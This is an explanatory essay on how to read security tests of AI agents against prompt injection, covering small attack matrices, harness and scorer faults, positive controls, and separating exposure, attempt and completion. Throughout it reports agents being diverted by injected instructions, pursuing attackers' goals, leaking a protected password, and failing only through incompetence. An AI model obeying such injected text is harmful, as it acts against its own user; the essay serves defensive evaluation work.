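# Interpreting agent security tests in which most attacks fail: luck, broken tests and real resistance

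## What a small attack matrix records and why a clean cell is ambiguous

A security test of an AI agent measures how often an attacker can make the agent act against its user. Testers usually choose a handful of attacks and models, try every attack on every model a few times, and count the runs that end in harm. Many of the counts are zero. How reassuring a zero is depends on the number of tries and why they failed, but a table of results shows only the number of tries.

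Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, published a large table of this kind for three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 21 scenarios that each give the defending model a job and a text that an attacker partly controls. A program checks the model's reply for one failure. In the paper-review scenario, the model decides on conference submissions and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. The attacker wins if the model accepts a paper whose scores are too low. In the password scenario, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not print it. A second language model plays the attacker, which writes a text, sees the reply and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Jain and colleagues call each sequence of rounds a battle.

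Each of the three models played both attacker and defender, which makes nine pairings. Each pairing fought five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945 battles in 189 cells of five. The attackers won 108 battles, or 11.4%. They won 25 of 315 against Opus, 30 of 315 against GPT-5.4 and 53 of 315 against Gemini. Only 3 of the wins came in the first round, and 60 came after the fifth. All 108 wins were in 41 of the cells, and the other 148 cells had a score of 0/5. Jain and colleagues warn against taking such zeros as guarantees of robustness, and their own follow-up runs produced attacker wins in some of those cells.

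### The parts of a test

The defending models in that benchmark had no tools, so an attack won by getting a model to produce a forbidden output, such as a password or a wrong verdict. An agent in the full sense also takes actions. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The tools may be email, a browser or a command line. A program called the harness collects the user's request, some standing instructions and descriptions of the tools into a list of messages and sends it to the model. The model answers with text or with a request to use a tool. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the result to the list and sends the list back, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished or the harness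 reaches its step limit. Changing the harness can affect the result as much as changing the model, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of both together.

Tool results are added to the same list as the user's request. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, hoping the model follows them. This is prompt injection, which *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also calls agent hijacking. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of the widely used agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

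An attack variant is one form of such an attack, with its own wording, placement in the material and goal. A run is one complete execution of the agent on one task with one variant. A cell is all the runs of one variant on one model, and it is clean if none of those runs was harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the attacker reached the goal.

The tester decides what counts as a successful attack. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the agent completes the malicious task end to end. By this rule, an agent that writes a backdoor into code but never pushes the code to the repository has withstood the attack. The same study ran every injection 50 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment so that nothing carried over. Setting up all 1,200 runs and reading their transcripts takes a lot of work, which helps explain why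 other testers stop at five runs per injection.

### Why identical runs differ

Each attack is run five times instead of once because an agent can act differently on the same input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, some randomness remains because the software that runs the model rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and the other requests it is handling at the same time. Web pages and other parts of the environment can also change between runs.

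Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They tested three models and two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, running each combination ten times. One agent, at temperature zero, solved 18.2% of the tasks in its worst run and 21.4% in its best. Results on individual tasks vary more than these averages suggest. Another agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five tries but only 15.5% all five times, so five identical runs would give a mixed result on more than a third of the tasks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then built on what it had already done.

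*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so the environment could not cause differences between runs. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each. The runs still diverged, and 60% of the first divergences came in the first two steps.

Neither experiment involved an attacker, but the same lesson applies to attacks. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that an agent which produces a secure solution in one run may produce a vulnerable one in the next, and that a single run or an average hides this. Jain and colleagues have direct evidence from attacks. They took 62 sequences of attack texts that had each won a battle and replayed them word for word, three times each, against the same model. Of the 186 replays, 125 won, about two thirds. Some of that drop is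 expected, because picking winners favours attacks that got lucky the first time. Even so, testers who had seen only one of the 61 failed replays would have recorded a working attack as harmless.

Chance affects some tests much more than others. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI assistants in automated software pipelines, reports a matrix with five runs per cell, and every cell was either 5/5 or 0/5. The paper calls such consistent results unusual for these agents.

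### An invented matrix

The numbers in the following table are invented. A team tries six attack variants on four models, A to D, running each variant five times per model with the same harness. Each cell gives the number of harmful runs out of five.

| Attack variant | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/20 |
| 2 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/20 |
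| 3 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 3/20 |
| 4 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/20 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/20 |
| 6 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/20 |
| All variants | 3/30 | 1/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 4/120 |

The overall attack success rate is 4 in 120, or 3.3%, and 21 of the 24 cells are clean. Models C and D may be secure, and four of the six variants may be ineffective, but the table doesn't establish either. Variants 1, 2, 4 and 6, which harmed no model, account for 16 of the 21 clean cells, and nothing in the table shows that they could have harmed any model.

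### Three explanations of a clean cell

In the invented matrix, the five clean runs of variant 1 on model A may be luck. If the agent fails against this variant 10% of the time, five runs will still all come out clean with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. More runs of the same kind would eventually show harm, and twenty more would include at least one harmful run with a probability of 88%. At a failure rate of 2%, that probability is only 33%, so twenty more clean runs would make a high failure rate implausible but not a low one.

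Five battles can miss an attack that sometimes works. Jain and colleagues repeated three of their scenarios with 20 battles per cell. Of the 27 cells, 19 had been clean at five battles. In the repeat, six of those 19 showed one or two wins in 20, and the other 13 stayed at zero. They chose the three scenarios after looking at the first results, so the proportion of six in 19 is a poor guide to their other clean cells.

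The runs on model A may also have failed to test resistance at all. The server may have rejected the request. The agent may never have opened the message containing the attack, or may have lacked the tool it needed to do the damage, or may have done the damage without the scoring program detecting it. If the fault is permanent, every further run will record zero until somebody repairs the test. An intermittent fault is harder to notice. A cell of five runs may then contain perhaps two or three real tries, and further runs will record harm at a lower rate than the agent's true one.

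The benchmark by Jain and colleagues includes a scenario about a confidential vendor assessment. Its main scoring rule checks one field of the reply for secret markers, and it found none in 45 battles. A broader rule that scans the whole output finds them in 24 of the same 45, including 11 of 15 against Opus and 12 of 15 against Gemini. Some of these hits may only repeat text the attacker supplied, so they can't be counted as 24 leaks. But the main table shows three zeros for this scenario, and readers can't tell them from the other zeros. Anthropic advises that when an agent's success rate on an ordinary task is 0% over many tries, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent. In a security test, a 0% attack success rate is good news, so testers have less reason to look for a fault.

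Finally, the agent may resist, meaning that it tends to withstand attacks that it receives and could carry out, including attacks outside the test. If model A resists, additional runs will stay clean, even after the team confirms that the attack reaches the agent and that the scoring works. Rewording the attack should also make little difference.

Opus in the paper-review scenario comes close to this. It lost none of its 15 battles in the first matrix, none of 60 in the repetition with three attackers, and none of 60 in a later series with Opus as the only attacker. Gemini lost 26 of 60 and 47 of 60 in those two follow-ups, so the attackers could write texts that worked on another model, and the scoring program could register an attacker's win.

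The comparison with Gemini made those zeros informative. Repetition alone can show that an earlier failure was luck, but it cannot distinguish a resistant agent from a test that never reached it, because both give zeros however many times the test is run. The clean cells in *GitInject* show the difficulty. *GitInject* tried ten paraphrases of each of two attacks that had failed when placed in the text of a proposed code change, and all twenty failed. In a configuration file, ten out of ten paraphrases of each attack succeeded, so the agent was able to do the harm. Readers would need to check the transcripts to learn whether the agent ignored the text of the code change or never took it in.

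The 21 clean cells of the invented matrix may have different explanations. Variant 3 harmed models A and B, so its wording works on at least some models, and its zeros on C and D are more likely than variant 1's zeros to be misses or resistance. A fault that affects only C and D, such as a tool they cannot operate, could still explain variant 3's zeros.

### What a zero can support

The weakest claim a zero can support is that no harm occurred in these runs. It requires only a complete record and a scoring rule that catches the harm in question, though the vendor scenario shows that the result can depend on which rule is chosen. Models C and D in the invented matrix, with 60 runs between them, would support this claim. The claim would also be true if no attack had reached the agent, so it doesn't show whether the agent is secure.

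Saying that the failure rate is low under these conditions is a prediction about future runs, so it requires enough runs that really tested the agent. Five are too few, since Jain and colleagues give a 95% interval that reaches 43.4% for a cell at 0/5. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, ran handwritten injections against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks and counted no successes in 140 runs. The highest true rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 2.6%. The same test setup had recorded successful attacks on two older models, so it was able to detect harm. The count excludes one banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment; with that task included, there were 2 successes in 158 runs. A low rate is a fair reading of this result for browser tasks and handwritten attacks.

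The claim that the system resists attackers goes well beyond what the test recorded, because it covers attacks and settings that the test left out. Saban put the same two models into a coding harness and hid handwritten injections in skill files, which are documents of instructions that a coding agent loads. The most effective of these attacks succeeded in 40 of 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. A smaller change of setting can also change the result. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one undefended model had an attack success rate of 0% on office tasks, 19% on banking tasks and 58% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. In the office example that the paper traces, the agent only had to read a calendar and report what it found, and it ignored the injected instruction it read there. In the banking and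 Slack tasks, the agent had to send money or post messages, and it could carry out the attacker's action along with the requested one.

Opus never accepted the forged scores in the paper-review scenario, but it revealed the protected password in 30 of 60 battles in the same repetition. A claim about attackers in general also has to account for people who keep searching for a successful attack. In the competition that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack against every model.

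## Checking that the clean runs tested the agent

A clean run is evidence about an agent only if the attack could have succeeded and the scoring program could have recorded the success. Testers can check, in order, whether the request reached the model, whether the run finished, whether the agent received the attack, and whether the scoring program could have recorded the harm. They can then check all of these steps together by running the test on a system known to be vulnerable.

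### Requests that never reached the model

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found the clearest failure by accident. They were studying Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark of 400 cases. In each case, an agent acting as, for example, a financial analyst or medical adviser gets a task, two ordinary tools and a third tool that belongs to the attacker. The third tool's description contains an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls this tool and the attacker's goal appears in the transcript.

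The benchmark's software starts every conversation with two system messages, which hold the developer's standing instructions. Two of the models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, accept only one, so the server rejected all 400 requests in four passes through the benchmark. No attack reached a model, but the benchmark reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% each time.

A failure of that size is obvious in the logs, but a partial failure is easier to miss. Bounite and Iklassov also tested a defence that puts delimiters around the user's task. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the defence caused 64 to 71 of the 400 cases to be rejected, compared with 4 without it. The benchmark counted the rejected cases as failed attacks and reported an ASR of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% for the undefended agent. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every pass, the ASR rose from 30.3% to 35.6%, so the defence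 had made the agent somewhat easier to attack, which the rejected cases had hidden.

They add a third verdict, inconclusive, to success and failure. A run is inconclusive if it ended in a server error, a rejected request, a crash of the client software, or a cut-off before the agent took any action. Testers then report the share of inconclusive runs beside the ASR and can calculate how much those runs could change it. In one pass with delimiters, 120 attacks succeeded, 209 failed and 71 were inconclusive. The ASR over all 400 cases is therefore between 30.0%, if none of the 71 would have succeeded, and 47.8%, if all of them would have.

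*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark for the software that connects agents to tools, has a stricter rule. It counts an attack as prevented only if the harm did not occur and the outcome shows what stopped it, such as a denied request. This works for access controls, but a model that ignores an injected instruction may leave no such sign, so testers of models need the other checks.

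A server error can also look like a decision by the model. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models attack a deliberately vulnerable server, with 100 runs each. The harness logged overload errors from Anthropic's servers as refusals, and it ended a run whenever it logged a refusal at the third step or later. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem then checked the full logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals, out of 1,135 calls, were overload errors. Erdem withdrew the figure because these errors had cut short 39 of the 100 runs.

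The logs held enough detail to tell provider errors from refusals. All 91 entries contained the same error text, and the errors came back after about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had already carried out four steps of the attack under the same instructions when the fifth call failed. A search for phrases such as "I can't" also found no refusals in ordinary prose. Erdem now recommends logging provider errors separately. The models in this study were the attackers, but mistaking errors for refusals would be just as convincing in a prompt injection test, because testers expect a secure agent to refuse.

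### Runs that ended early

Such faults can affect a large part of a test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of all runs because of crashes, login errors and similar problems. It kept the runs in which the agent ran out of time and graded the state the agent had left. In 11.8% of these timed-out runs, the agent had solved the task. Security testers should score timeouts too, since an agent may send stolen data before running out of time. A timeout without harm is weaker evidence of resistance than a completed run without harm, because with more time the agent might have reached the attack or acted on it.

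Crashes need a rule as well, because the agent may have caused them. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer infrastructure, counts every run in which the agent has started work, including those in which it breaks its own environment. If something fails earlier, the testers leave the run unscored and repeat it. Without this rule an agent could get a second try by doing damage, and in a security test that damage may be what the attacker wanted.

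Repeating failed runs can bias a result if testers choose which ones to repeat after seeing the scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up programs, accounts fully for its runs, listing 768 that were scored, 215 that failed because the provider's interface failed, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled, and several smaller groups. It selected runs for the results by their completion time and status, never by their score.

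### Exposure to the attack

A run can start and finish normally without the agent ever receiving the attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a prompt injection benchmark with this problem. The harness inserted an attack only if the description of where to put it matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks were missing from the test material, yet the benchmark counted all 43 as attack trials.

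Shaw's replacement harness requires an exact address for each attack, such as a file name or a database column. It does not start if the address does not exist or if the user's task gives the agent no reason to read the material there. These checks ensure that the agent can reach the attack, but whether the agent reads it can still vary from run to run.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how often an agent encounters the attack at all. The study used 20 office tasks, each solvable with three tool calls, and placed an injection at one of five positions in the sequence of tool results. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 12 of 20 runs at the first position, 4 at the second, 2 at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. The agent had often finished before it reached the later injections, so this decline doesn't by itself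 show that it grew more resistant as it worked. By Rashidi's count, it encountered the attack in 18 runs at the first position, 7 at both the second and third, 4 at the fourth, and 1 at the fifth.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had no harmful runs at any position. According to Rashidi, this was partly because the model was reluctant to call tools and partly because it resisted the injected instructions it did receive. A run without a tool call could not expose the model to the attack, so only runs in which it received the injected instruction are evidence of resistance.

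Rashidi used a rough method, inferring exposure from the number of tool calls. In one task, the agent called the poisoned tool first although it was meant to come third. A log of the text that entered the model's context is more reliable. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used traces of this kind for 14,560 runs. In 21.6% of them, the attacker's text reached the model but the trace met the criteria for neither full nor partial success. Those runs did test the agent, so testers can go on to ask why the attacks failed.

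Testers can also make sure the model sees the attack by inserting it directly into the model's context. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) does this and repeats only the next step. This allows a controlled comparison of models, but it doesn't measure how often a working agent would have opened the poisoned material.

### A scorer that can record harm

The vendor assessment in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues showed how a narrow scoring rule can miss harm. A rule can never record harm if it requires a call to a tool that the harness does not offer, or data from a column that is in no table. Shaw's harness checks for both mistakes before the first run.

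The benchmark that Shaw audited also counted some failed attacks as successes. It recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs by this rule and by one that also checks what the agent did with the tool. The ASR was 21.7% under the first rule and 1.2% under the second.

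Testers can catch both kinds of error with two prepared transcripts, one in which the harm plainly occurs and one in which the agent does only what the user asked. They can also run the tasks without any attack. Rashidi ran all 20 tasks this way, and the scorer recorded no harm.

When a language model does the scoring, it can fail to give a verdict, and without a stated rule for such cases, the missing verdict can easily end up in the results table as a zero. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a security benchmark for business assistants, used a language model to judge whether agents had noticed something suspicious. For 9 runs, the judge's output was unreadable or the provider refused the request. Six of these runs contained something suspicious, and for them the benchmark counts the agent as having noticed only if it asked for verification. *CoSec* (2026), another agent security benchmark, includes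 a run in a result only if its transcript and the scorer's output are present and readable.

An ASR of zero is much stronger evidence of resistance after these repairs. Shaw retested an open model with a previously reported ASR of 62.8%. In the corrected harness, the model read the attack in 41 of 43 cases and followed it in none. Shaw does not claim that the model is robust, because the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to it.

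### Positive controls

A positive control deliberately produces harm to show that the test can detect it. The most common kind replaces the model with one known to be vulnerable and keeps the attack, task, harness and scorer the same. If the attack succeeds, this shows that its wording can work, the harness can deliver it, and the scorer can record the result. In Rashidi's study, GPT-4o-mini was the vulnerable model. The injections that failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 at the first position had succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 12 of 20 runs.

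This control matters because a failed attack looks the same whether the attack was broken or the model resisted it. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that automatically searches for text that makes a model give a forbidden answer. A mistake in handling one kind of whitespace lowered the attack's success rate by 28%. Such characters often disappear when the software prints the model's output, so testers may read the transcripts and see nothing wrong. If they know roughly how often the attack should work on a vulnerable model, they can notice the drop and look for a fault.

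An attack that works on a vulnerable model doesn't prove that the model under test is able to do the harm. The model under test may lack a permission or be unable to make tool calls in the format the harness expects. Bounite and Iklassov excluded four models because they made no tool calls in the format of Agent Security Bench. Each would have had an attack success rate of 0%, because attacks in that benchmark succeed only through a tool call.

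In a second control, the user directly asks the tested agent to do what the attacker wants. For example, if the attack tries to get the agent to send a customer list to an outside address, the user tells the agent to send the list there. Testers do this in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment with invented data and accounts, so that nothing leaves the test. If the agent sends the list and the scorer records it, the tools and permissions allow the harm. The agent has done nothing wrong in this control because it followed its own user's request.

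If the agent doesn't carry out the action when its user asks for it, the transcript should be checked for the reason. An error message from the tool points to a fault in the test. If the model refuses, it may be unwilling to take this action for anyone. It would then also resist an injection that asks for the action, but the clean runs would not show that it can tell an attacker's instructions from its user's. A milder action that the model would take for its user would test this better.

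Before the main test, Shaw gave each model ten simple tool tasks unrelated to security. One model passed easily, although an earlier evaluation had described it as unable to use tools. The environment in that evaluation had not matched the tasks. Simple tasks like these show that a model can use tools in general, while the outright request shows that it can perform the specific action being tested.

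*ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, contains results that work much like both controls. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with four types of attack placed in the web environment, at most 5.4% and 2.3% of the time. Two of these types, pop-ups and distracting content, reached the attacker's goal against the older GPT-4o in 42.3% and 39.3% of runs, so the attacks could work. Direct prompt injection, another attack type in the benchmark, succeeded against each newer model in about a third of runs, so both models could do harm that the scorer would record. Their low rates on the other attacks are therefore good evidence of resistance to those attacks.

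Even a successful control can mislead. *VAST* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for security holes, warns that a working example attack does not prove that a scenario contains the intended weakness. It withdrew seven topics after an audit and kept five others only as limited models of the real weakness. In a prompt injection test, a vulnerable model might take the harmful action because the task itself suggests it. Rerunning the control without the injection would reveal this.

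In the invented matrix, variants 1, 2, 4 and 6 harmed no model, so the team should first try them on a model known to be vulnerable. Models C and D had no harmful runs, so the team should also test them with the outright request. A single success shows that harm was possible, and the team can use the control's success rate to help calculate how much the zeros rule out.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of the tools

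A run can pass all these checks and still owe its result to a detail unrelated to security. Bounite and Iklassov found such a detail in Agent Security Bench, which stores the names of an agent's tools in a Python set, a collection without a fixed order. The order depends on a number called the hash seed, which Python normally picks anew each time a program starts. The seed therefore determines where the attacker's tool appears in the list the model sees.

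They tested seven models on a server set up to give identical answers to identical inputs. Two passes with the same seed produced the same 400 verdicts. When they changed only the seed, up to 17% of the verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B changed. Its attack success rate (ASR) moved by at most 5 points, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. Tool order accounted for all the changed verdicts. In 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, no verdict differed.

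Sorting the tools by name makes the order stable but introduces a bias. In this benchmark, the names of the attacker's tools all begin with a capital letter, and those of the ordinary tools are lowercase. Computers usually sort capitals first, so the attacker's tool goes to the top of a sorted list and to the bottom of a reversed one. Llama-3.1-8B tends to favour the first tool. Of the 400 attacks on it, 118 succeeded with the reversed list and 193 with the sorted list, a difference of almost 19 percentage points. The difference was between 6 and 7 points for two other models and at most 2.5 for the remaining four.

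For a small matrix, five runs with the same tool order may therefore all miss an attack that works in another order. Bounite and Iklassov propose a keyed order, in which a random key determines a separate shuffle of the tools for each case. Anyone with the key can repeat the test exactly, and averaging over several keys evens out the effect of position. With a fixed key, changing the hash seed no longer changed any verdict. The ASR of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.1% over twelve keys, compared with 29.5% for the reversed list and 48.2% for the sorted one. The highest figure is the relevant one if real attackers can choose their tool's position.

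A proposed margin test compares two systems, such as an agent with and without a defence. The tester runs both systems at two seeds and measures the share of verdicts that change between seeds, *m*₁ for one system and *m*₂ for the other. Each changed verdict moves a rate by one case, so the difference between the two attack success rates can shift by at most *m*₁ + *m*₂. The tester credits the defence with an effect only if the difference is larger than this margin at both seeds.

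The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other. Changing the seed altered 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin was (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points. Both reductions were smaller than the margin, so the defence failed the test. A second defence, which wraps the task in a warning, passed because it lowered the ASR of Mistral-Nemo-12B by 26.2 and 25.1 points, more than the margin of 6.2.

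The margin test is deliberately strict. It assumes that every changed verdict could have gone against the defence, so it can reject a real effect. In a later comparison, planned in advance and using eight new keys, the sandwich defence did lower the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B, by 4.8 points.

A defence that passes the margin test may still be a poor one, because the agent may have stopped calling tools. Of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B, 76 (69%) ended without any tool call. The share of cases with at least one tool call fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. The warning also helped when the agent still acted, as the ASR in those cases fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. On Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters also passed the test, but the ASR did not fall among cases with a tool call. Across the four decreases that passed, between 35% and 69% of the stopped attacks ended without a tool call.

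### Which runs to count

Bounite and Iklassov count a run without tool calls as a failed attack rather than an inconclusive run, because the model received the request and did not act on it. They separately report the attack success rate (ASR) among agents that called tools. In Rashidi's tasks, the attack arrives in a tool's output, so an agent that calls no tool is never exposed to it. A run without tool calls can therefore belong in one rate but not in another.

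Suppose the team behind the invented matrix reads the logs of model D's 30 runs. In 5 runs, the server failed before the agent did anything. In another 8, the agent finished its task without opening the document that contained the attack.

| Model D's runs (invented) | Runs | Counted end to end | Counted given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed before the agent acted | 5 | No | No |
| Finished without opening the poisoned document | 8 | Yes | No |
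| Opened the poisoned document | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 17 |

The end-to-end rate, 0/25, estimates how often an attacker who plants this document would cause harm in tasks like these. Runs in which the agent never opens the document count toward this rate. The rate given exposure, 0/17, estimates how often model D does what the attacker wants once it has read the attack, so a claim that the model resists injected instructions needs this denominator. The original 0/30 shows only that the team recorded no harm in 30 runs.

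The end-to-end rate is the probability of exposure multiplied by the rate given exposure. In Rashidi's study, the end-to-end rate for GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second. Exposure fell from 18 runs in 20 to 7 in 20, while the rate given exposure fell only from 67% (12/18) to 57% (4/7). Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the agent reaching the attack less often. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that plant false memories in an agent, calculates the end-to-end rate by multiplying the share of attacks that enter the memory, the share of those that the agent later retrieves, and the share of those retrieved that it uses.

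If the end-to-end rate is low because the agent often didn't see the attack text, an attacker could raise it by moving the text to a document the agent has to open. Model D's 8 unexposed runs are no evidence that it would resist the attack then. If the task never gave the agent a reason to open the original document, the task was badly designed, and the team should fix it before counting those runs.

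Leaving out the 5 crashed runs is fair only if the crashes had nothing to do with the attack. If all 5 had ended in harm, the rate over 30 runs would be 17%. The team should also check which variants the crashes occurred in. If all 5 were in variant 6, that variant was not measured, and the table should list it as untested instead of 0/5. Even the 17 exposed runs average fewer than three per variant.

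## Finding out why an attack failed

Once a team knows which runs exposed the agent to the attack, it can learn why no harm followed by reading their traces, which record what the agent read, wrote and did with its tools. The results table shows a zero whether the agent recognised the attack or tried to obey it and mistyped an address. But an agent that recognised the attack may well recognise similar ones, while one that mistyped an address may carry out the attack next time.

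### Sorting the exposed runs

The person reading a trace should first look for an attempt, meaning any step toward the attacker's goal, even just opening the settings page that the attacker wants changed. If there was an attempt, the reader then looks for what stopped it. This may be an outside control, such as a denied permission, a filter, or a user who declined to confirm the action. Otherwise the agent failed by itself, for example because it sent a malformed tool call or ran out of steps. If there was no attempt, the reader checks whether the agent commented on the injected instruction.

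Model D in the invented matrix had 17 exposed runs, and the team sorts them as follows.

| Outcome of an exposed run | What the trace contains | Model D's runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and refused | A remark that the instruction is suspicious, and no step toward the goal | 5 |
| Ignored without comment | No remark and no step toward the goal | 3 |
| Attempted but not completed | At least one step, then an error, a wrong turn or the step limit | 9 |
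| Blocked by an outside control | A step that a permission, a filter or a person stopped | 0 |
| Total | | 17 |

Some runs fit two rows. An agent may open the settings page, then call the instruction suspicious and return to its user's task. This counts as an attempt, but the team should note that the agent stopped itself. The team also has to decide in advance how much weight to give an attempt. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats an attack as successful once it has diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker never reaches their goal. This rule is cautious for judging a defence, but it produces much higher success rates than a rule that requires harm.

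Silent runs are the hardest to interpret. In one public benchmark, the user asks the agent to comment on a software issue that contains the injection. The agent can post the comment without reading the issue, so a run recorded as silent may actually be an unexposed run. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced this task with one in which the right comment depends on what the issue says. The agent then has to process the text around the injection, so a silent run is better evidence that it can read an injected instruction without following it.

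### From exposure to harm

An attack does harm only if the agent receives it, attempts what it asks, and completes the attempt. The probability of harm is therefore a product of three factors:

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(attempt given exposure) × P(completion given attempt)

Runs that an outside control blocked count as attempts without completion. Without the 5 crashed runs, model D has 25 valid runs, and its attack success rate (ASR) is 17/25 × 9/17 × 0/9 = 0. The agent received the attack in 68% of the valid runs, attempted the harmful action in 53% of those, and never completed it. If it had refused in all 17 exposed runs, its ASR would also be zero, but because of the middle factor instead of the last.

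The difference between a failed attempt and a refusal matters when the test conditions change. If a new version of the harness repaired a faulty tool and one attempt in three then succeeded, Model D would cause harm in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, even though it attempted to carry out the attack no more often than before. If every attempt succeeded, the rate would be 36%. A model that refused every time would still have a rate of zero after the repair.

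The team should also check which variants the nine attempts came from. If they all belong to one variant whose goal requires a tool that model D cannot operate, the 53% reflects that variant more than the model.

### Agents that tried and failed

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured attempted and completed attacks separately. They planted injections in working copies of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and the forum Reddit. The user asked for something simple, such as a comment on a post, while the attacker had a goal such as deleting a project or changing an account's email address. Pairing 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two forms of injection gave 84 cases. An attack counted as completed if a program found that the site's final state met the attacker's goal. To identify attempts, a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions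 and judged whether the injection had diverted the agent.

The injections diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures. Two agents would look equal in a table of attack success rates because both scored 0%, but the injections diverted one far more often than the other. They diverted GPT-4o, which had a warning in its standing instructions, in 16.7% of cases. They diverted GPT-4o-mini, which ran in a different harness, in 53.6%, although OpenAI had trained it to give text from tools the lowest priority. GPT-4o finished 86.9% of its users' tasks, while GPT-4o-mini finished only 29.8%.

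Evtimov and colleagues also labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after encountering the injection served the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, but often clicked on irrelevant things while still pursuing the attacker's goal in its written reasoning. The agents in the study were generally poor at web tasks, and none solved more than 21% of a set of ordinary tasks on the same sites. The abstract of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence".

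Some attacks failed more because of their design than because of the agent's skill. Injections that put the attacker's goal in a web address diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 81.0% of cases but never achieved the goal. Plain-text injections diverted it in 26.2% of cases and achieved the goal in 7.1%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, which worked from screenshots, could not see the whole address after following the link. An attacker who learned this could put the instruction somewhere else.

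*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop through mouse and keyboard. Its 864 cases placed injections on websites to cause harm on the user's own machine. Most runs began on the page with the injection, so the agent did not have to find it first. The researchers ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded. GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%.

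The attacks that tried to steal files through the forum or the file-sharing site had an ASR of 0% on every agent, although attempt rates ranged from 8% to 88%. Stealing a file takes several steps, because the agent has to find it, extract its contents and send them somewhere, whereas deleting one takes a single command. The harness also stopped each run after ten steps, which may have cut some thefts short. GPT-4o completed 30% of the thefts on the chat site, where sending data is normal, so its 0% on the other two sites depended on how awkward it was to steal files there.

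Attempt rates can also reverse a ranking. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 74.4% of the attacks, compared with 64.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older model still looks safer by ASR (31.2% compared with 42.9%) because it was worse at completing the attacks it attempted.

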